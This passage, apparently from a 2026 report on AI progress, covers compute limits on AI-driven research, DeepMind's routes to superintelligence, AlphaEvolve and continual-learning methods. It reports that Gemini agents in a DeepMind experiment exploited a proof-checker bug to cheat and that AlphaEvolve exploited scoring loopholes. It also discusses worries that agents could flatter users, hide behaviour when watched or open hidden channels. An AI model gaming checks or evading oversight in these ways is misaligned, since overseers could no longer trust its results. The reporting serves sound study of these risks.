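The simple model leaves out experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and adding AI researchers does not add chips. Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers, with the computing power for experiments held constant, raises research effort by only 41%. The first case in the table would then no longer accelerate, and each doubling would take about 23% longer than the one before.

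Whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra labour can keep raising output even when computing power is fixed, but if it is below 1, fixed computing power limits output however much labour is added. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from how the balance between computing power and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

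Whitfill and Wu's basic version gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, so labour could replace computing power fairly easily. But frontier models grew so much that an experiment at frontier scale needed far more chips in 2024 than in 2014. When they took this into account, their estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that labour can't replace computing power at all. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

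Davidson has argued that AI researchers could often speed up progress even with limited compute for experiments. Over the past decade, companies could run fewer near-frontier experiments as frontier models grew, yet algorithms kept improving quickly. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and catch bugs before a run starts. More efficient algorithms also mean that each experiment needs less compute, as long as experiments don't grow to match.

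Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision is a reason for caution, because its agents made great progress with small models but the method Anthropic tried on a production model brought no measurable gain. Whitfill and Wu's evidence is also limited, because it covers only four companies and ends before AI agents did much research. During the period they studied, computing power grew faster than the number of researchers, whereas automation would suddenly give companies far more labour per chip.

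METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the underlying analysis. A bottleneck that doesn't matter when research goes twice as fast could still become the main limit at ten times the speed.

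### Telling acceleration from a one-time gain

One year of data isn't enough to tell which of these patterns Anthropic is following. For example, an index that used to rise by 14 points a year might rise by 26.6, or 1.9 times as much. If a one-time improvement caused the extra 12.6 points, the index should rise by 14 again in the second year, for a two-year total of 40.6. If the pace has settled at the higher rate, the total should be 53.2. If progress is speeding up further progress, the total should be more than 53.2.

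The most useful check is therefore to repeat METR's estimate with each new generation of models and see whether the speedup factor keeps rising. A steeper trend alone won't identify the cause, because a new training method can have much the same effect as AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that the arrival of reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

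To separate the two, evaluators need records of the inputs. They could measure how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls, and compare that with growth in staff, experiments and AI labour. If efficiency improved faster and faster while staff and chips grew at their usual rates, AI labour would be the likely explanation. METR saw data of this kind, but Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress.

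A company could also test the effect of AI directly by giving some randomly chosen research teams only the previous generation of models for a few months. This would slow the company's progress, and METR's trouble recruiting programmers suggests that many researchers would object. But the comparison would not depend on anyone's guess about how fast they work, and repeating it with each generation would show whether new models help more than the last ones.

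Revenue provides a check from outside the companies, since customers pay for work that benchmarks may miss. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. Some of that growth came from customers who might otherwise have paid OpenAI, so the combined revenue of all developers is a better measure. But combined revenue also depends on prices and how quickly businesses adopt new tools, and it can surge when models become good enough for a new kind of work, even if the pace of research hasn't changed.

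## Google DeepMind's four routes beyond human-level AI

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling, new paradigms, AI that speeds up AI research, and large collectives of agents. They first published the paper in June 2026 and have since revised it. Developers can follow all four routes at once, and progress on one may help the others.

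The document is a research report by 14 authors, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, not a company schedule. It gives no target dates and leaves open how large each obstacle is, so it is better evidence of what the lab's researchers consider possible than of what Google plans to build.

### Scaling and new paradigms

Scaling up models, data and computing power is the only route with enough of a track record to base a forecast on. The argument for it is that intelligence is a kind of search. A learner searches for the explanation that best fits its data, and a planner searches through possible futures, so more computing power allows more search. But exhaustive search fails on almost any realistic problem. Chess engines play well because they are good at selecting which positions to examine. Scaling therefore tends to need better algorithms too. With today's models, adding more test-time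 compute also stops helping fairly soon.

New paradigms could arrive gradually or suddenly. Gradual change would extend current models, for example with a much larger memory or the ability to learn after release. A sudden shift would replace the network design, the training method or even the type of chip. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods need additions even to reach AGI. They think a sudden shift, which nobody can forecast, becomes more likely if the current approach stops improving.

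Gradual change is already visible in training budgets. According to Genewein and colleagues, the training stages after general pretraining have begun, over the past year, to use as much computing power as pretraining or more. In early 2025, reinforcement learning was still a tiny part of the total computing power used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

### What Hassabis thinks is missing

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, gave his own list of missing abilities at Davos in January 2026, while he was still running the lab. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* records his conversation there with Kantrowitz (2026), in which he named continual learning, better memory and better long-term planning. He also wanted models to make more efficient use of their context window, the text they can take into account at once, by keeping only what matters.

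He thought AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, but that scaling existing ideas might be enough. He was sure that large foundation models would be a key component of AGI but unsure whether they would be all of it. For whatever else might be needed, he was interested in hybrids such as AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a separate search method.

In February, at a summit in New Delhi, Hassabis added consistency to the list of what current AI systems lack. Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still get elementary problems wrong if they were worded in a certain way. Hassabis calls this "jagged intelligence".

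Hassabis forecast in January that AGI was five to ten years away, and in February that it was five to eight, so no earlier than 2031. Legg gives a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Both forecasts can be right because Hassabis defines AGI much more demandingly. He wants a system with every human cognitive ability, including the creativity to invent general relativity or a new genre of art, and in January he added physical skills. Genewein and colleagues require only the abilities of the median person.

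AI has since proved theorems far harder than the Erdős problems that Hassabis played down in January. This doesn't meet his test, which is for AI to come up with an important conjecture or theory itself. Even so, he has begun to sound more confident. In a note to staff on 5 August 2026, which he and Pichai published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". He gave no date, so it is unclear whether he has shortened his forecast.

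The same notes announced that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, now leads Google DeepMind and oversees its Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis became the lab's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and still runs the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior researchers, left to start a company that aims to speed up scientific discovery. The changes followed model delays and several departures, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

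Legg and Hassabis also direct the DeepMind Institute with James Manyika, a Google president. The institute is an online platform for essays about AGI, and it opened on 16 September with an introduction and four essays. One argues for keeping models' chains of thought readable, and another evaluates eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption. Stephen Cave wrote about utopian thinking, and Hassabis contributed a proposal for testing frontier models. By 24 September the institute had published three more essays, on cheating among agents, sharing AI's benefits globally, and societies of agents.

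The institute's introduction says that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute describes its essays as their authors' views, not Google's, so, like *From AGI to ASI*, they are not a company plan.

### Many copies of a human-level system

The collective route would produce superintelligence by organising many AGI agents, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single member could. A company could design such a group, or one could grow out of a market in which agents buy and sell services. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people communicate slowly. An AI executive could in effect talk to every worker, which would allow much larger groups to work under central direction.

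This route could work even if individual models stopped improving at human level. Genewein and colleagues argue as follows:

1. A computer can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned.
2. Effective compute keeps growing, so a developer can run more copies, and run each one faster.
3. Millions of fast copies could divide up hard problems, as companies and research fields do.
4. Such a group could outperform any human organisation, although no single copy was a genius.

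Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) that the number of AIs a given stock of computers can support, adjusted for progress, could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a developer able to run 1,000 copies of an AI could run 625,000 two years later.

A million AGI copies working at ten times human speed would do 10 million person-years of work in a year. That is fifty times the labour in Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence, if that bar is taken as 20,000 experts working for ten years, or 200,000 person-years. However, AGI only has to match the median person, and a million people who don't know physics could not replace a physics department. The comparison therefore depends on the copies already having expert knowledge, as current models do in many fields.

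The weakest point of the multi-agent route is that identical agents may gain little from working together. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from their members' different skills and ideas. Copies of an agent can clearly work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far they can provide that variety. In today's groups of agents, the specialists are often the same model given different prompts.

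Statistics gives a sense of what is at stake. If N agents estimate the same quantity and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation, a million agents count as a million. With a correlation of 0.2, they count as about five. Copies trained on the same data will tend to make the same mistakes, so asking more of them for an opinion soon stops helping. The formula doesn't apply when copies do different jobs. A thousand copies that each repair a different file can still repair a thousand files.

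Experiments with existing agents fit this distinction. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which agents could split into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent. The models tested are now about a year old, and newer ones may coordinate better.

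Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision gives more direct evidence of the problem with identical agents. The agents soon settled on similar ideas unless people gave each one a different starting point.

Developers could add more variety by training some copies as specialists and then copying those. This is a good practical answer, but it gives up part of the original argument because some copies would then have improved. The argument is strongest for work that divides into many parts with checkable results, such as much programming and some research. It is much less convincing for problems where everyone is stuck for the same reason.

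Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may first arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They compare this to earlier leaps in the history of life that also depended on cooperation, such as the move from single cells to bodies. The comparison is imperfect because the cells in a body share their genes but develop into very different types.

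### Three ways for AI to improve AI

Most discussion of recursive self-improvement concerns AI that writes better AI software. Genewein and colleagues describe this as one of three mechanisms and name each after a part of human evolution:

- **Genetic: better code and designs.** AI improves the training methods, network designs or chips of the next generation.
- **Memetic: reusable data.** AI spends computing power to produce proofs, tools, notes or worked solutions, and later AIs learn from them or look them up.
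- **Cooperative: division of labour.** Agents specialise, which frees up resources for more agents and further specialisation.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing program, shows how much a system can improve by training on data it generates, even when its code stays fixed. It played against itself, used search to find better moves than its network first suggested, and trained the network on the results. The improved network then guided the next round of search. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, but these games have clear rules and undisputed results.

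People rely heavily on division of labour. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to grow all his own food, even with access to every physics book. There is less reason to expect the same effect in AI, because one model can already do many jobs. Genewein and colleagues find that today's groups of AI agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising, and they leave open whether that will change.

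### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a working example of AI that improves code and designs. It searches for better programs by a method modelled on evolution:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a promising program from its database and shows it to Gemini models, along with other good versions and their scores.
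3. The models propose changes to the code. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator scores each new version. Good ones go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The database keeps different kinds of solutions so that the search doesn't converge on one early success. Gemini's parameters stay the same throughout, and the system stores what it has learned in the programs.

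Its best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. A program can treat a large grid as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones and repeat the method at every level, so the saving compounds. For 1,024 × 1,024 grids, which have five levels, the new method uses (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90 times as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 10% fewer. The saving in time could be smaller because chips are also limited by how fast they move data.

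Google has used some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries directly in its own systems. Novikov and colleagues (2025), who built AlphaEvolve, report that a new scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve also made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Here an AI helped to train its successors, but a 1% saving is far too small to start a runaway process.

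AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics is broader. When Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Later in 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tested it on 67 problems and found further improvements, but also found that it would exploit loopholes in their scoring code. AlphaEvolve finds objects and programs, such as a better packing of shapes, but doesn't prove that nothing better exists. It also works only where someone can write an automated evaluator, which rules out most questions in science and everyday work.

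### Five obstacles to faster progress

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that could slow or stop progress beyond AGI. The best known is the data wall. Training sets are growing faster than people write new text, so developers could run out of good text later this decade. The supply of video and other media would last longer. Models can produce unlimited text, but repeatedly training them on their own raw output makes them worse.

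The most promising way around the data wall resembles AlphaZero's training. A model uses extra computing power to improve on its first answer, and the next model learns from the improved version. This requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones, so it should work best in mathematics and programming, where the data problem is already least severe. Simulations and agents' own experience can provide more data. Genewein and colleagues think the data wall may only slow progress.

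Four other bottlenecks concern resources, methods and politics:

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Money, energy, chips or the speed at which chips exchange data can't keep up | Income from AI, more efficient methods, more construction |
| Limits of neural networks | Problems such as invented facts or weak planning need a different approach | Additions to current methods, or a new paradigm that AI helps to find |
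| Harder research | Each advance takes more work than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead governments to limit development | Economic and military competition, and weak international coordination |

As evidence that research gets harder, the paper cites a finding by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Part of that growth comes from increased spending, though. At constant spending, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year and the same increase would take nearly two years, which is still far quicker than training people. The extra AI researchers would add thinking time, but they would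 also need to run experiments.

The last row differs from the others because people could choose a slowdown for good reasons. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this and note that regulation can also steer AI development towards better uses.

### The evaluation problem

Every form of AI self-improvement needs a way to tell whether a change improved the system. As AI passes human level, comparing it with people stops being useful, and people can't check its work quickly enough. Nobody knows how to build a practical test of general ability at that level. Relying on a weak test is worse than making no progress, because a strong AI can find the test's flaws and learn the wrong thing.

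A September 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind showed how this can happen in a group. Researchers gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to trick the automated grader. The agents had a message board, a shared library and private messages. When the problems got hard, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial statement. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the trick spread in 27 minutes and 14% of the agents cheated.

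About a quarter of the agents objected. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes how they checked suspicious proofs, warned others, filed complaints, organised boycotts and proposed fixes for the checker. But they could not punish the cheaters or call in the researchers. The researchers think such powers could have contained the cheating. They also recommend giving agents open, monitored channels, because agents without any may create hidden ones.

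All 100 agents in the experiment ran on Gemini, yet some cheated while others objected, so agents running on the same model can behave differently depending on what they see and do. This is encouraging for oversight by other AIs, but it comes from a single case study. Objectors that share a model with the cheaters may also miss the same tricks or be persuaded to drop their objections.

Genewein and colleagues suggest several ways to test superhuman AI. Systems could compete against each other, which is how programmers already rank chess engines that no person can beat. One AI could write tests for another. Developers could also judge AI by its progress on open scientific problems. Contests and AI-written tests can produce scores quickly, but a system could do well on them without being good at much else. Scientific progress is a more meaningful measure, but it provides too little feedback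 to guide rapid improvement.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of the 14 authors, proposes the remaining bottleneck as a hypothesis. Current models learn mainly from words, symbols and ideas that people have created. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't produce new basic concepts, because forming them requires something that experiences the physical world and connects it to symbols. On this view, models can combine human ideas very well but may never go beyond them.

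Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as they use today, but with only the science known before Newton. The researchers think it highly unlikely that the model would work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because people in 1600 couldn't have worked out relativity either. That took three centuries of new mathematics, instruments and measurements, none of which the imaginary model has. Hassabis has proposed a fairer test, which is to give an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it arrives at general relativity. In 2025 he said AI would clearly fail. Many researchers would also dispute Lerchner's philosophical claim about experience, and an AI might invent useful concepts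 even if it experiences nothing.

Recent achievements don't settle the matter. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of ideas, and creating a new field. They place most AI discoveries so far, including proofs of new theorems, in the first two groups. The boundary with the third is blurry, because a hard proof can introduce a concept that later opens up a new field, and people may take years to recognise this.

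If the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues think that collectives could still get past human level through numbers and speed. But adding copies wouldn't supply a concept that every copy lacks, so numbers would help mainly with problems that existing ideas can solve. A more direct solution would be to let AI form concepts from raw sensor data and test them by acting in the world. Progress would then depend on the pace of physical experiments, because faster chips can't speed up a chemical reaction or the growth of a crop.

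## Models that keep learning after release

An AI that learned by acting in the world would have to keep what it learned, which today's frontier models can't do by themselves. Their parameters stay the same from release until the developer trains a new version. If a user explains how an office files its invoices, the model can use the explanation for the rest of the conversation but then loses it, unless another program saves it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep old memories but can't form new ones. Continual learning, one of the abilities Hassabis listed as missing, means learning after release without losing earlier knowledge.

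### Why developers freeze the parameters

One reason is testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a model accumulates during its working life: benchmark results, a review by testers who try to make it misbehave, compatibility checks with other software and, increasingly, approval from an outside organisation. These all apply to one exact set of parameters, so changing any parameter puts them in doubt. *In-Cell Learning* describes this as a bigger drawback than the computing time.

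Another reason is that one set of parameters serves many customers, so something the model learned from one customer could appear in an answer to another. *RADE* (2026) points out that researchers have recovered memorised training text from language models. Malicious users could also teach a shared model falsehoods.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on new material damages what it learned earlier. A model with two parameters, a and b, can illustrate this. It predicts that a coffee costs a, and that a coffee with a cake costs a + b. So far it has learned only that the pair costs 6, and its parameters happen to be a = 1 and b = 5, so it predicts that price correctly.

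The developer now trains the model on one new fact, that a coffee costs 3. Each step halves the gap between *a* and 3 and leaves *b* unchanged, because the price of a coffee doesn't depend on *b*.

| Training steps | Coffee, a (correct: 3) | b | Coffee and cake, a + b (correct: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 5 | 7.75 |
| Many | 3 | 5 | 8 |

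The model has learned the new price and lost the old one. Setting a = 3 and b = 3 would have fit both, but the new training data contained only the new price. In a large model, each parameter contributes to many facts and skills, so correcting one can disturb others that seem unrelated.

A common remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new training. In the example, training on both facts together for 20 steps brings both prices to within 0.03 of the correct ones. But the developer has to store the old data and keep paying to train on it.

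Elastic weight consolidation needs no old data. It adds a penalty for moving parameters that mattered before:

total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, Fᵢ estimates how important that parameter was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty on a counts as much as the error on the new fact, a settles at 2, halfway between 1 and 3, and both prices are wrong by 1. A large network does better when it can learn the new task using parameters that matter little to old ones, but a strong penalty that protects old knowledge still makes new learning harder.

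### Notes, longer contexts and adapters

The simplest approach stores lessons as text without changing the model. After each task, a program saves useful facts or rules in a database, and before the next task it retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to the prompt. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) did this with Mistral Large, an open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 5. Success rates rose as the memory filled up, while the same models without it showed no improvement. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, so they have an interest in the result.

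People can read, correct and delete notes, but a note helps only if the program retrieves it at the right moment, and some skills, such as playing the violin, are hard to write down. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested several approaches on sequences of changing tasks and found that methods that rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on future ones. Reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters, handled changed facts best, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards.

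A developer can also give the model a longer context and keep everything in it. In a standard transformer, each token attends to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the attention computation. Compressing the text into a memory of fixed size saves computing power but loses detail. With either method, the model loses what it learned when the context is cleared.

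Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small set of trainable parameters to a frozen model. A network stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers. For each grid W, LoRA trains two much thinner ones, A and B, and uses

W′ = W + BA.

If the weight matrix W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter made of two matrices, A and B, with a rank (thickness) of 16 holds 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A developer can remove the adapter if it causes trouble, but its size limits how much it can change the model.

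*Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that trains a new adapter every day on Wikipedia edits, news and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. It chooses among the adapters based on the question, and replays recent, new or difficult examples. This improved scores for both current and older knowledge by three to four points. However, the adapters accumulate, and at the size in the example, a year's worth would hold almost three times as many numbers as the original grid.

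The remaining approach is to update the model's parameters during use. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores an agent's experiences and trains on them repeatedly in the background while the agent keeps working. On one adversarial task, this system forgot less than a model that relied on its context, and what it learned helped more on later scenarios. Replaying stored experiences was critical to learning from so few of them.

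A model that keeps learning after release no longer has the fixed parameters that safety tests refer to. *In-Cell Learning* tries to address this by letting a compressed model change its parameters only within limits that leave the released file unchanged. The paper proves that training can't cross those limits, but one of the eight steps in its overall argument is still open.

### Titans, a memory that updates as it reads

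Titans, a family of network designs from Google Research, lets part of a model learn while it processes text. The designs combine three kinds of memory (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, *Titans*, 2025). Attention gives the model precise access to the latest stretch of text. A small neural network keeps a compressed record of earlier text in its parameters. A set of fixed values holds general knowledge about the task.

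For each token x, the model computes a key k and a value v. Roughly speaking, the key is a label and the value is the information filed under it. M should produce v when given k, so its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖².

After each token, two equations update M's parameters:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.

The gradient ∇ℓ acts as a measure of surprise. It is large when M's output is far off and small when M already stores the information, so unexpected material changes the memory most. θ controls the weight of new surprise. η carries over some earlier surprise, which helps M store the tokens that follow a surprising one. α sets how much M forgets. All three vary from token to token, and the model learns during its original training how to set them.

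Suppose M is a single number, m, that multiplies the key. It starts at 0, and the first token has k = 1 and v = 4. With θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 4) = −8, so S = 2 and m = 2. If the same pair comes up again, the gradient is −4, half its earlier size. S is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, and m becomes 0.9 × 2 + 2 = 3.8, close to the correct value of 4. To look something up later, the model computes M's output for a query without changing M.

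*Nested Learning*, by some of the same researchers, builds on Titans in a design called Hope. Hope adds a chain of memory blocks that update at different speeds, whereas the corresponding blocks in an ordinary transformer never change after training. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they stored. Slower blocks can preserve some of that lost knowledge, and the design lets the fast blocks recover it.

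Behrouz and colleagues trained versions of all three designs from scratch:

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 17.92 | 15.60 | 14.39 |
| Average accuracy on eight language and common-sense tests | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Finding a number hidden in 16,000 tokens | 94.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| The same kind of search with several keys | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% |

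The first two rows come from models with 1.3 billion parameters. Titans and Hope predicted text better than the transformer, but were much worse at retrieving an exact detail. One would expect this from a compressed memory, and it would be a serious weakness for an agent that has to remember a file name or an account number. A version of Hope that keeps full attention did about as well as the transformer at retrieval.

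Another experiment tested forgetting more directly by having models learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. A model that relied on ordinary context lost nearly all its gains when it learned one language after the other. In the same sequential test, a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's results from learning each language separately.

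However, a memory like Titans' is a form of learning from context under the definition in *Nested Learning*, and what it has learned disappears with the context. It helps more with very long documents than with learning from one month to the next. A developer could save the memory after each session, but would then face the usual problems of privacy, testing and forgetting.

Independent evidence is mixed. In *Titans Revisited* (2025), Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt Titans from its description because Google had not released the code. The memory improved results on text, film recommendations and time series. But when they froze the rest of the network and let the memory alone learn from new articles, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place. They suspect that the frozen parts couldn't use what the memory had learned. Their models were small and read text in short chunks,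 so this failure may not apply to a larger Titans.

### How far these methods work at frontier scale

As of late 2026, the published evidence for models that update their own parameters still comes from models much smaller than those at the frontier. The largest Hope model trained from scratch has 1.3 billion parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as DeepSeek's R1 from early 2025. Behrouz and colleagues also converted existing models with up to 8 billion parameters, and these beat other continual-learning methods at sorting text into a growing list of categories. *Decision Titan* (2026), an October follow-up, applied the memory to small maze tasks.

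The exception is notes kept outside the model, which Tablan and colleagues got to work with a recent Claude model. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January that he wanted something deeper than putting a user's data in the context window. He called Google's Personal Intelligence feature "baby steps" and said the technique for changing the model itself over time "has not been cracked yet". Developers may have made progress since then without publishing it.

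Frequent releases partly close the gap, because each new model can learn from newer data, but they don't teach a model how a particular office works. For that, *RADE* recommends handling different kinds of learning on different timescales and changing the model's parameters for only some of them. It compares this to a theory of the brain in which one system quickly records events and another slowly absorbs what they have in common. This seems the most practical approach for now, since a customer's new address belongs in a database, while the parameters are the right place for a general improvement in programming.

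### The case for an era of experience

Some researchers want learning after release to become the main source of an AI's ability. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). The agents they describe would learn mostly from their own actions over months or years. For example, a health assistant might track a user's sleep and exercise for a year and adjust its advice based on what had worked.

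Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human data limits what AI can achieve. In their view, imitating people can reproduce their abilities but is unlikely to surpass them in many important fields, and the best human data is running out. Human data also doesn't contain the theorems and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. They also argue that using human judgment as a reward adds another limit, because a model that learns to please expert raters can't discover a strategy that those experts undervalue.

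They also argue that human reasoning contains mistakes that only contact with the world can correct. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved beyond each stage by making predictions and running experiments.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

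Later progress supports only part of this argument. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. Frontier models have now proved conjectures that no person had proved, so starting from human data hasn't confined them to what people already know. But those models were also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which is a form of experience. The results fit Silver's more radical view less well than the weaker claim that imitation alone isn't enough.

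### Where the rewards would come from

Silver and Sutton argue that agents can find reliable feedback in the real world, even though most activities have no equivalent of a game's score or a proof checker's verdict. They point to measurable signals such as costs, exam results, crop yields, heart rates and energy use. They call rewards based on such signals "grounded" because they measure what an action caused instead of what an expert expected it to cause. People can also supply these signals, as when someone who has eaten a cake reports whether it tasted good, which is more informative than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

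That answers where signals come from but not which ones to pursue. An agent that maximised a user's daily steps could ruin the user's knees. Silver and Sutton propose a second neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. Learning then happens on two levels:

1. The agent learns to act in ways that raise the current reward, such as a mix of steps, sleep and resting heart rate for the goal "improve my fitness".
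2. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the mix to increase satisfaction.

If the agent pushed for too many steps and the user complained of sore knees, the second level would reduce the weight on steps. This way, a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning. Silver and Sutton think the same process could correct a badly chosen goal before it did much harm, though they don't guarantee it.

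The reply is a sketch without experiments, and it moves part of the problem to the second level, because a user's satisfaction is also a score that an agent could learn to exploit, for instance by flattery. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that misleading feedback could move an adaptable reward further from its intended goal, and that an agent might learn to recognise when people are watching and hide behaviour they would reject. Reward hacking on much simpler tests makes this a serious concern.

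Many real-world signals also arrive late. A language exam may come after months of lessons, and the result doesn't show which lesson helped. Silver and Sutton see an advantage in the delay, since the time physical experiments take could limit how fast AI improves itself. They acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and that AI could be harder to understand if it stopped thinking in human terms.

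### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue these ideas at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company registered in November 2025. Its stated aim, quoted by The Decoder, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, Adshead (2026) describes the planned systems as reinforcement-learning "superlearners". The Google Cloud deal, announced in June, gives the company access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

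Ineffable was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. None of the six new "cofounders" founded the company, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*. But three of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019.

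Ineffable doesn't appear to have published any research results or a target date. The fullest account of its approach is still the 2025 paper, which reports no new experiments. The company's record therefore consists mainly of its staff's work on games, where an agent can play millions of matches and the result of each is clear.

Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. On Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network. His claim goes well beyond the algorithm's published tests, which mainly showed that a network could keep learning new things, not that it would remember old ones.

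### Safe Superintelligence

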